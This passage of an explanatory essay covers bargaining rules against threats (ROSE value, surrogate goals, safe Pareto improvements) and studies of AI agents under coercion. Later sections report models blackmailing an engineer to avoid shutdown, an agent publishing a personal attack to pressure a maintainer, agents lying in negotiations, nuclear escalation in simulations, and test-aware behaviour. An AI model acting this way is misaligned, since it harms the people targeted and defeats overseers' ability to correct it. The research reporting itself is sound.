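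Displacement of attacks to organisations outside the ban will be much harder to detect than a fall in attacks on those it covers. Suppose the covered organisations suffer 200 attacks in the year before the ban and 160 in the year after. If attacks are independent, a fall of 40 is about twice the difference that chance would typically produce, so it would be reasonable evidence of a real change. But if all 40 attacks moved to private firms that had been suffering 2,000 a year, those firms would see an increase of only 2%, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 63 attacks. If the attacks spread across the world, they would be even harder to find. The ban would then seem to have prevented 40 attacks that had only moved elsewhere.

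Attackers' own records could help settle the question. Leaked chats might show gangs telling their members to avoid British hospitals or to look for private firms instead. If the price of stolen access to a British hospital fell relative to that of a similar hospital abroad, that would suggest that criminals expected hospitals to obey the ban. If the price of access to private British firms rose at the same time, criminals were probably switching targets.

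Researchers should also measure how much harm each attack does. If attacks on hospitals fell by 20% but each one did 50% more damage because the hospital couldn't buy a decryption key, the total damage would rise by 20%. The ban might still be worthwhile if it took enough money away from the gangs to prevent attacks on others, but hospital patients would be worse off.

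## Can bargaining be arranged so that threats gain or harm less?

A hospital that obeys a ban on ransoms still loses its files if the attackers follow through. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the bargaining. The ROSE value, Diffractor's rule for dividing gains, is meant to make weapons worthless to their owners. Surrogate goals leave threats as profitable as before, but give the threatener something harmless to threaten, so the target loses less by refusing.

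### A rule that pays nothing for a weapon

The CoCo value gives Alice $4,750 for her button because it scores an action by how far ahead of Bob it would leave her. The ROSE value counts only what she could earn from an action if Bob responded in his own interest. For two sides who can pay each other, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose one side acts first, and the other would respond with whatever is best for itself.
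2. The side that acts first pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and keeps the rest. It picks the action that leaves it with the most.
3. If another pair of actions would produce a larger total still, the responding side proposes switching to it. The side that acted first gets the same as in step 2, and the responding side keeps the remainder.
4. Repeat the calculation with the order reversed, and average the results.

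Let T be the largest total that sides 1 and 2 can reach, and let S₁ and S₂ be what each gets when it acts first. Side 1's value is then

[S₁ + (T − S₂)]/2 = T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

This is Nash's formula with S₁ and S₂ in place of what each side would have after a breakdown.

The Kalais' example of two hot-dog vendors shows how this works. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they can sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. If the first vendor acts first, he goes to the beach. The second could earn $100 by sharing the beach or $80 at the airport, so the first pays him $20 to take the airport and keeps $580. If the second vendor acts first, he goes to the beach, pays the first $60 to take the airport, and keeps $140. They would earn more in total by swapping places, so the first takes the beach, brings the second's earnings up to $140, and keeps $540.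 Averaged over the two cases, the first vendor gets $560 and the second $120. The second earns $80 at the airport, so the first pays him $40 to sell there, compared with $160 under the CoCo value.

If the second vendor gets a free device that can destroy $500 of the first vendor's earnings wherever he goes, the second vendor's CoCo value rises from $240 to $490, but his ROSE value is still $120. If he acts first and uses the device, the most the first vendor can get for himself falls by $500, but so does the total they could share. The second vendor can extract only the difference between those two amounts, which hasn't changed. Diffractor proves that if every player gets buttons that destroy other players' payoffs at no cost, nobody's ROSE value changes, however strong or unequal the buttons are.

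Alice's button is also worth nothing under this rule, because she does best by not pressing it. If pressing it earned her $500, Bob would owe her $500. In Schelling's terms, Bob has to pay for warnings but not for unconditional threats.

When only Alice can act and Bob can only pay, Diffractor shows that no other rule satisfies five conditions: the two sides maximise their total, neither gets less than it could guarantee alone, duplicate actions make no difference, extra actions never hurt Alice, and free destructive buttons have no effect. The proof starts with a simpler game and builds up to this one.

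1. Give Alice an action that produces the ROSE payoffs directly, and otherwise only those of her real actions that leave Bob at least as well off. Each can now guarantee at least their ROSE payoff. These payoffs add up to the largest total, so they must get exactly that.
2. Add free buttons that destroy any amount of either side's payoff. By the last condition, nothing changes.
3. Put back Alice's other real actions. None gives either side more than its ROSE payoff, so each is equivalent to the special action followed by some destruction. Duplicates make no difference.
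4. Remove the buttons and the special action. Alice can't gain from having fewer actions, and she can't lose because her favourite real action still guarantees her ROSE payoff. Bob gets the rest of the largest total.

Diffractor has no equally satisfying proof for games in which both sides can act. Extending the rule to larger groups was also harder than it looked. In one test case, the residents of a shared house face a bomb, modelled as a player that needs $1 not to explode. Diffractor's first extension gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would have exploded and destroyed the house. The final version puts all the players in a random order and averages what each can extract, hence the name random-order surplus extraction.

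### Bakers, obstinate players and timers

One commenter asks how an honest baker could make a living under this rule. He has already baked a loaf and can hand it over or bin it. Neither choice is worth anything to him, so the customer owes him a cent. The commenter suggests that he phone her before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread would commit to paying $1.01, and one with a 50% chance of wanting it could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. This covers his costs, but he still makes only a cent.

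A ransomware gang that holds a decryption key is in the same position as the baker, since it loses almost nothing by handing over the key and gains nothing by keeping it. The rule distinguishes them only if we apply it before the bread is baked or the files are locked, because a customer would pay a baker to bake but no victim would pay a gang to lock its files.

The baker does much better if nothing can happen until both sides agree on a price. In such problems, the ROSE value splits the gain evenly, so a widget worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9. The rule's recommendation therefore depends heavily on which choices one side can make alone in the model.

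When people can't pay each other, the rule may return several solutions, and each side will argue for its favourite. Diffractor suggests using the same rule to bargain over which solution to choose, for as many rounds as necessary. Each successful round would raise what both sides are sure of getting, so they would soon be arguing over very little and could stop. Diffractor calls this a "best bad idea" and hasn't proved that it works. A commenter objects that an obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute. Diffractor replies that such players may always exist, but that others can at least make sure they gain nothing from the threat.

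A bigger problem is that the theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other side does. Extortion is conditional, and Diffractor admits that conditional threats can still benefit the person making them. Suppose Alice can set a timer to press her button unless Bob pays her $1,000, and the model counts paying as one of Bob's actions. If she acts first, Bob's best response is to pay, so she ends up with $11,000. If Bob acts first, he keeps his money, and she does best by leaving the button alone and ending up with $10,000. Her ROSE value is the average, $10,500.

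If she set the timer for all of Bob's $10,000, her ROSE value would be $15,000, slightly more than her CoCo value. In Christiano's example, a 1% group with a similar device would get 50.5% of everything, the average of 100% and 1%. Diffractor defends ROSE by arguing that a threatener's gain is now proportional to what it demands, not how much it could destroy. This reduces the incentive to build more destructive weapons than the demand requires, but it does little for a target who could lose everything. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though the rule still needed a lot of work.

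Any such rule also works only if people follow it. Alice has no reason to accept getting nothing for her button unless she expects Bob to refuse any deal that is worse for him, so Bob still has to commit credibly to refusing.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gave the idea its name. In Baumann's example, someone who wants money but cares more about staying alive decides to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.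 If she refuses to pay, the extortionist may make the sphere rather than kill her.

Few people could change what they care about in this way, but they might be able to change what an AI agent acting for them cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Both threats would cost her the same and should be equally likely to work, but burning the money would not harm Bob.

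The same method would work for Alice's button if Bob's agent treated her burning $500 as just as bad as Bob losing $10,000. Suppose she demands $1,000, the agent pays 60% of the time, and she carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

| What happens | Chance | Alice has | Bob has after an ordinary threat | Bob has after a surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 60% | $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
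| The agent refuses | 40% | $9,500 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $10,400 | $5,400 | $9,400 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $4,000 on average, but Alice still makes an average of $400 per threat, and her share rises to 55% whenever the agent pays. Baumann says that surrogate goals don't prevent the loss of resources to extortion or stop a threatener from growing more powerful. A 1% group that successfully demands 2% of the other side's resources each round would overtake it after 34 rounds, with or without a surrogate goal. With one, however, a refused threat no longer leaves Alice with everything that remains, since she has slightly less than half after burning her $500.

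If Bob had his agent refuse more often because he now loses nothing by refusing, surrogate threats would work less well and Alice would go back to threatening his money. He also has to convince her that the agent really has the new goal. Baumann notes that once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about the goal can threaten it. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it, and an AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start. The agent might also want to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. To prevent this, Baumann suggests committing the agent to never changing its goals again, for example by making it value keeping them.

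### Making both threats equally attractive

Baumann thinks that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting it by targeting what those people originally cared about. Making threats more attractive would lead to more extortion, and it is easy to do by mistake because making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike killing someone. If Alice's surrogate threat cost $100 to carry out instead of $500, the payment rate at which a $1,000 demand breaks even would fall from 33% to 9%.

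Threateners also differ in their costs, which they usually know better than their targets do. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much each kind of threat would cost to carry out, for example in damage to its reputation. Suppose half of all threateners would lose $300 by carrying out an ordinary threat and the other half would lose $700. A surrogate threat that costs $500 to carry out wouldn't deflect the first half. One that costs just under $300 would deflect both halves, but the second half would then break even if 23% of targets paid, rather than 41%.

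A death threat can put pressure on a whole family, whereas a threat to make a sphere affects only the relative who cares about spheres. An extortionist might therefore keep making death threats unless the family coordinated its surrogate goals.

Baumann suggests that surrogate goals can be combined with a policy of refusal, preferably with the surrogate goal adopted first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate. But if Bob's agent never pays, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could have the agent refuse every ordinary threat and pay in response to 5% of surrogate threats. Alice would still lose money on average by making either kind of threat, because 5% is far below her break-even rate. But if she was going to threaten him anyway, she would do better with a surrogate threat, which can't hurt him.

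### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

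They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** the model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model gets further training on examples in which the responses to surrogate threats match those to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** the model first checks for a surrogate threat, then translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
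- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured how closely the model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting did much worse.

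The surrogate goal is useful only if it doesn't affect the agent's other decisions. In 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money without threatening anyone, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 if it couldn't. Simple prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

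All of these models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 was done in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. More capable models might translate threats more easily, but they might also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat can't hurt anyone.

In preliminary tests, some models tended not to give in to any threat. That would have made the experiment trivial, so the researchers changed the prompts to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models then often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect this comes from the models' training text, in which people who make odd threats usually have a reason to think the listener cares. They added instructions not to give in to pointless threats. Without such instructions,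 an agent using one of these models could lose its owner's money to someone with no power to harm either of them.

The experiment covers only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real firm might respond to negative advertising with its own campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would also be the best test of how a surrogate goal affects shares.

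### Better outcomes without predicting the bargaining

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea for people who let representatives play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play. The people can agree to rule out some strategies and have their representatives value outcomes differently.

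*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play. A safe improvement avoids this question by keeping the strategic situation the same while improving the results. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that would otherwise fight over territory, but instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have.

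In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have players write down their moves and agree in advance on what they will actually do for each combination. The table shows their example, a version of Chicken in which the players can also pay each other.

| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
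| First dares, second swerves | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Each of the first player's payoffs moves a fifth of the way towards 6, so she has the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. If she swerves on paper and the second player dares, then in reality she can dare while he swerves, which gives her 6 and him 1. She then pays him 4, so he ends up with the same 5 as in the original game and she gets 2 instead of 1.

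The players could also sell the benefit of avoiding a disaster to an outsider. If Bob's agent refused, Alice would leave the button alone, but Bob would give the outsider his $10,000 and Alice would give $500. Both would end up as if she had pressed it, so their incentives wouldn't change. With a 40% chance of refusal, the right to these payments is worth $4,200 in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players split the price equally, which would raise Alice's average to $12,500 and Bob's to $7,500.

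Alice and Bob both do better than with ordinary threats, and nobody destroys anything, but Alice now holds 62.5% of the total on average, compared with 50% without the threat. A safe Pareto improvement protects Bob only compared with a situation where Alice is already threatening him. Expecting the sale also gives Alice a reason to make disaster look likely beforehand, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme rules out commitments that would do this before the sale.

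### Agreeing on an improvement

Two sides may agree that some improvement is better than fighting but disagree about which one to adopt. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the second values those two the other way round, and both value slot 3 at 1. If each assistant insists on its person's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen. A renegotiation program keeps the original demand, but if the demands clash, it accepts an improvement that the other program also accepts, such as slot 3.

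Their main theorem says that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each side gets the least it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. If both use programs that renegotiate this way, neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The most important assumption is that the other side won't punish a player for being willing to renegotiate.

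If Alice can demand only $1,000, this guarantees Bob at least $9,000 and Alice at least $10,000 after a refusal. Bob is much safer, but Alice no longer loses $500 when he refuses. The chance of payment she needs to break even falls from one third to zero, so even a small chance makes a threat worthwhile. An arrangement that reduces the threatener's losses from conflict can therefore increase the number of threats, even if it makes each one less harmful.

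The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, discusses a closely related problem. An agent that expects an improvement to soften any conflict may demand more, so others will agree to the improvement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands. The agenda considers two tests for this. An agent passes the weaker test if it would demand the same whether or not the other side took part. It passes the stronger test if it would do so whatever it believed about the other side's participation. It is an open question which test agents would insist on.

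The timing of commitments may also matter. If an agent fixes its demands before it gets a surrogate goal, whoever chose those demands had no stake in threats against the surrogate, so the other side might reasonably suspect that the agent is asking for more because it has less to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to find out which early decisions could make safe improvements impossible later. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then left nobody to give that approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The center's agenda suggests an exception for that case.

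The center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to tell AI companies about this risk. It also wants AI systems to help with the research, but reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material. It still expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless the systems or their overseers have already made a commitment that rules them out.

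## How do current AI agents behave when they threaten or are threatened?

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements depend on assumptions about how AI agents will act when someone threatens them, but there is little direct evidence of how they do act. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Inter-Agent Influence* that they know of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. Their most useful experiment for studying this is a negotiation in which two agents have to agree on a time for their users to meet.

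### Threats over a meeting time

The two users prefer different times, but at least one slot is acceptable to both. The agents take turns sending messages and placing a hold on a slot, and the negotiation succeeds when their holds match. The researchers give the first agent 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no meeting.

When both agents had instructions to negotiate fairly, 96.8% of runs ended on an acceptable slot. The first agent then received instructions to use coercive pressure, and two ways to apply it. It could file a review of the other agent's user, which would stay on that person's professional record and be visible to management. It could also report the other agent for misconduct, which might lead to that agent's suspension. The other agent received a notice whenever the first agent did either.

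The threatener got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline. But 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting, which never happened at baseline, so the threatener's average score rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Coercion helped in nine of the 18 pairings of threatener and target models, and hurt in seven.

The result depended heavily on the target. The average scores in this table follow from the percentages and the scoring rule.

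| Target | Threatener got its preferred slot | No meeting | Threatener's average score | Its average at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 79% | 20% | About 0.80 | About 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 73% | 26% | About 0.74 | About 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 13% | 83% | About 0.15 | About 0.50 |

A threatener in this game gives up a nearly certain 0.5 for a chance of 1, so it breaks even if the target gives in half the time. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini gave in much more often than that, and Sonnet 4.6 much less often. When Sonnet 4.6 refused, the threatener didn't gain anything, but both users lost a meeting that would have suited them.

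The share of runs without a meeting is probably too high, because the coercion runs mistakenly ended after eight messages instead of the 12 allowed in the other conditions. Every run without a meeting hit this limit, and about 5% of runs reached a deal in the eighth message, so some targets would probably have given in later. But for coercion to be worthwhile against Sonnet 4.6, the model would have had to give in within four more messages in more than two fifths of its runs without a meeting.

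The experiment also can't separate the effect of threats from that of stubbornness, because the threatener's instructions barred it from conceding, suggesting other times or arguing its case. Two of the six models in that role were Claude models, which hardly ever stated a threat, so in about a third of the runs the target probably faced an agent that refused to concede but made no threat. Smith and colleagues also tested agents told to hold out for their preferred slot by honest persuasion. Those agents got it in 36.3% of runs, and 34.9% ended without a meeting even with the longer limit. Much of the deadlock under coercion may therefore have had little to do with the weapons.

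Lying worked much better than threatening. Agents that were allowed to deceive got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs and failed to agree in only 13.4%, with an average score of 0.78. A target that resists open pressure may still believe a false claim about someone's calendar.

### What the target had to lose

If the two calendars mirror each other, the threatener's preferred slot is a bad one for the target, which scores zero on the same scale whether it gives in or lets the talks fail. The only harm it suffers by refusing is the bad review or the misconduct report. Bob would lose $10,000 by refusing Alice, and a hospital might lose its patient records, so real targets could be more willing to give in than these agents were.

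On the same assumption, the threatener's share of the combined score rose from about half to 98%, but the combined score fell by 45%, so the threatener was barely better off than before.

Each negotiation also started afresh, so a target could not benefit later from having refused. If threateners could recognise Sonnet 4.6 and knew how seldom it gave in, they would do better to offer it the compromise and threaten only the other two models. Sonnet 4.6 would then get an acceptable slot nearly every time, while the users of the other models would keep losing. A record of past dealings could make refusal much more valuable than it looks in this experiment. Such a record could also help a threatener by showing later targets that it had filed damaging reviews before.

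In the study's other experiments, when agents that reviewed requests rejected a threat, they usually described it as coercion and stated that it had no bearing on their decision.

### Which models are willing to threaten?

Models differed greatly in whether they followed an instruction to coerce. In those other experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. Across all the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 stated a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All 21 threats came in the scheduling negotiations and concerned a negative review or a report.

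If a model refuses to make threats, someone who wants a threatening agent can choose another model. Instructed threats are the kind that matter for ordinary extortion, because a criminal who uses an AI agent, as one did in 2025, already has a motive. Experiments that instruct agents to make threats can't show whether an agent would threaten someone on its own initiative. Researchers have studied that mainly by giving models a goal and an opportunity for blackmail.

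### Blackmail to avoid being shut down

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published experiments in which models worked as agents in fictional companies. In some scenarios, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to 96% according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). A model in this position resembles a threatener with nothing to lose, because it faces the same shutdown if the engineer refuses as it would if it made no threat.

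Anthropic's later models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In a scenario where it could send emails or run programs, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

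Training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, one of them blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues did as well or better by training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This method needed far less training text, and the conversations were nothing like the tests.

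Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can improve a test score without removing the underlying problem. A bargaining agent is likely to meet opportunities for threats that are very different from the test scenario of an engineer with a secret, so a blackmail score is weak evidence about how the agent would respond to them.

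Results also vary widely between scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* used its own test of coercive behaviour, with 200 runs for each model and each version of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved coercively in 41.5% of runs with the standard prompt. Grok-4 did so in 4.5–7.5% of runs depending on the wording, Claude Opus 4 in 1.5–3%, and GPT-4o in none. Coercion fell when the prompt expressed trust in the model, but did not clearly change when it expressed distrust. The evidence for this effect comes almost entirely from Gemini, because the other three models seldom coerced anyone.

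At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions to act for its owner. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It did the harm first and applied the pressure afterwards, much as ransomware does. Publishing the attack took almost no effort, and the agent didn't need to know a secret about the maintainer.

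Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned this possibility, but a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that suspects a test might behave more safely because of its training, or less safely because it expects no real consequences. The blackmail rate in a test could therefore understate or overstate the danger.

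### Simulated nuclear crises

In the blackmail scenarios, the target is a fictional person who has little chance to respond. Simulated crises put a model on each side. Early studies of these crises used simple scenarios, often with a single decision. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models of the time tended to escalate conflicts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let the models play for much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in scenarios such as a contest over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

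On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

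In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as raising its alert level. In 95% of games, someone used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. But the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and after only 18% of the attacks.

Even this overstates how much the models gained by threatening, because de-escalating only meant choosing a less violent action. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the start line, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. By comparison, the real states in Sechser's dataset fully met 41% of the demands they faced, although few of those demands involved nuclear threats.

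Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also be responsible. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model that gave up territory moved closer to defeat and gained no future peace in return. A threat can extract a concession only if the target prefers conceding to fighting, and a game that counts only victory gives the target little reason to concede.

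The models were also playing characters. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so it is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the role. Gemini often wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a strategic asset, which is the fourth of Ellsberg's methods for making a threat plausible. Gemini won only four of its 12 games against the other models.

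### Credibility and restraint in the crises

Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once it escalated to nuclear threats and strikes, it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but didn't adjust. When Sonnet 4 played itself, both sides rated each other's statements as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Credibility was equally high when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike. These are single games, but they fit Schelling's point that for a threat to work, the target must also believe that giving in will spare it.

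GPT-5.2's restraint may have put it at a disadvantage in this game. In scenarios without a deadline, it usually announced mild actions and carried them out. Its opponents came to trust that it would hold back, and they escalated. It lost all four of these games against the other models, even though it had more nuclear power than they did. The algebra of counter-threats predicts this result for a restrained side facing an opponent of similar strength, but four games are far too few to measure the size of the effect.

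GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every one of them, sometimes after many turns of restraint had led its opponents to expect more restraint. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident in the simulation had raised a lesser choice to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it. Extortion usually involves a deadline, so tests of bargaining agents should include one. All three models have successors, to which these results may not apply.

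### Does wording change how models use leverage?

The wording of instructions can make agents much more likely to escalate, even without a deadline. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models took part in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. They chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time with neutral instructions, 28.6% when the instructions framed the dispute in coercive terms, and 10.9% when they stressed fundamental rules of international law. Someone who wanted an agent to make threats might therefore get further by describing the situation as a contest of power than by giving it a direct order that it would refuse.

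The same sensitivity makes it hard to predict how a target will respond. In the experiment on surrogate goals, for example, Oesterheld and colleagues instructed the target always to give in to highly effective threats, so its willingness to give in came partly from the prompt. If a company gave its agent the opposite instruction, the agent might nearly always refuse.

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models from 2025 with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power than the other. People adjusted to the situation and to what they learned about the other side. The models tended to fix on extreme positions within the range of possible deals, regardless of their leverage. Neither side could destroy anything in these negotiations, but the finding matters for threats because Nash's formula assumes that payments depend on how much harm each side can do. An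 agent that ignores its leverage might demand too much when its threat is weak, causing the threat to fail, or too little when its threat is strong. Models have changed a lot since 2025, so this weakness may already have shrunk.

### Recognising a threat

An agent that is supposed to refuse threats has to recognise them, as do researchers who label transcripts. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studies a negotiation game in which both agents lose their results if they claim more of a resource, such as stone, than there is, so either agent can ruin both results. Under the paper's labelling rules, an agent makes a threat if it vows to take all the stone unless its partner leaves it some. Explaining that claiming too much would cancel both results counts as a threat only if the agent uses the explanation to apply pressure.

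The two messages can contain almost the same facts, and an agent can easily disguise the first as the second. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, addresses this problem. According to Smith and colleagues, it examines how language-model agents reason about threats and offers, but doesn't test how well they can use them.

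## Would committed AI agents protect groups that refuse to threaten?

A person who has sworn never to pay can still give in. Once Alice's timer is running, Bob saves $9,000 by breaking his word, and Alice knows it. If he hands the negotiation to an AI agent built to refuse every threat, she can no longer count on panic or exhaustion. Some current models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the scheduling experiment, already give in to pressure much less often than others.

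An agent can also build a reputation faster than a person. If it negotiates for thousands of firms under one policy, threateners learn from each refusal what to expect from all its other clients.

Sharing an agent would also solve part of the free-rider problem. As with a large insurer, each refusal would protect the agent's other clients, and with enough clients, their savings could exceed the victim's extra losses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could use commitment devices such as escrow payments and assurance contracts. An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed it, so no firm would have to start refusing alone.

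### Agents that read each other's programs

Unlike a person, software can show the other side exactly how it will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a setting in which people each submit a program to act for them, and each program can read the others' code.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Both are better off if both share than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space while the other shares. In an ordinary one-off game, neither would share. Tennenholtz has each submit a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise doesn't.

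When both programs contain the rule, both share. If one programmer submits anything else, the other program no longer shares, and that programmer ends up no better off than if neither had shared. Neither programmer can gain by switching programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

The rule is fragile because an extra space in one program would stop the two programs from cooperating. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. Other programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search far enough, but notes that mutual refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium.

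Bob could use the same idea against extortion. His program would refuse every demand, and Alice's program would read it and not press the button. Neither of them could do better by changing programs. Bob wouldn't have to threaten anyone, so a restrained group could use this method too.

### Extortion can be stable too

Alice could instead submit a program that presses the button unless Bob's program pays $1,000, and Bob could submit one that pays exactly that. Neither could gain by changing programs here either, as in the earlier game where they committed without programs.

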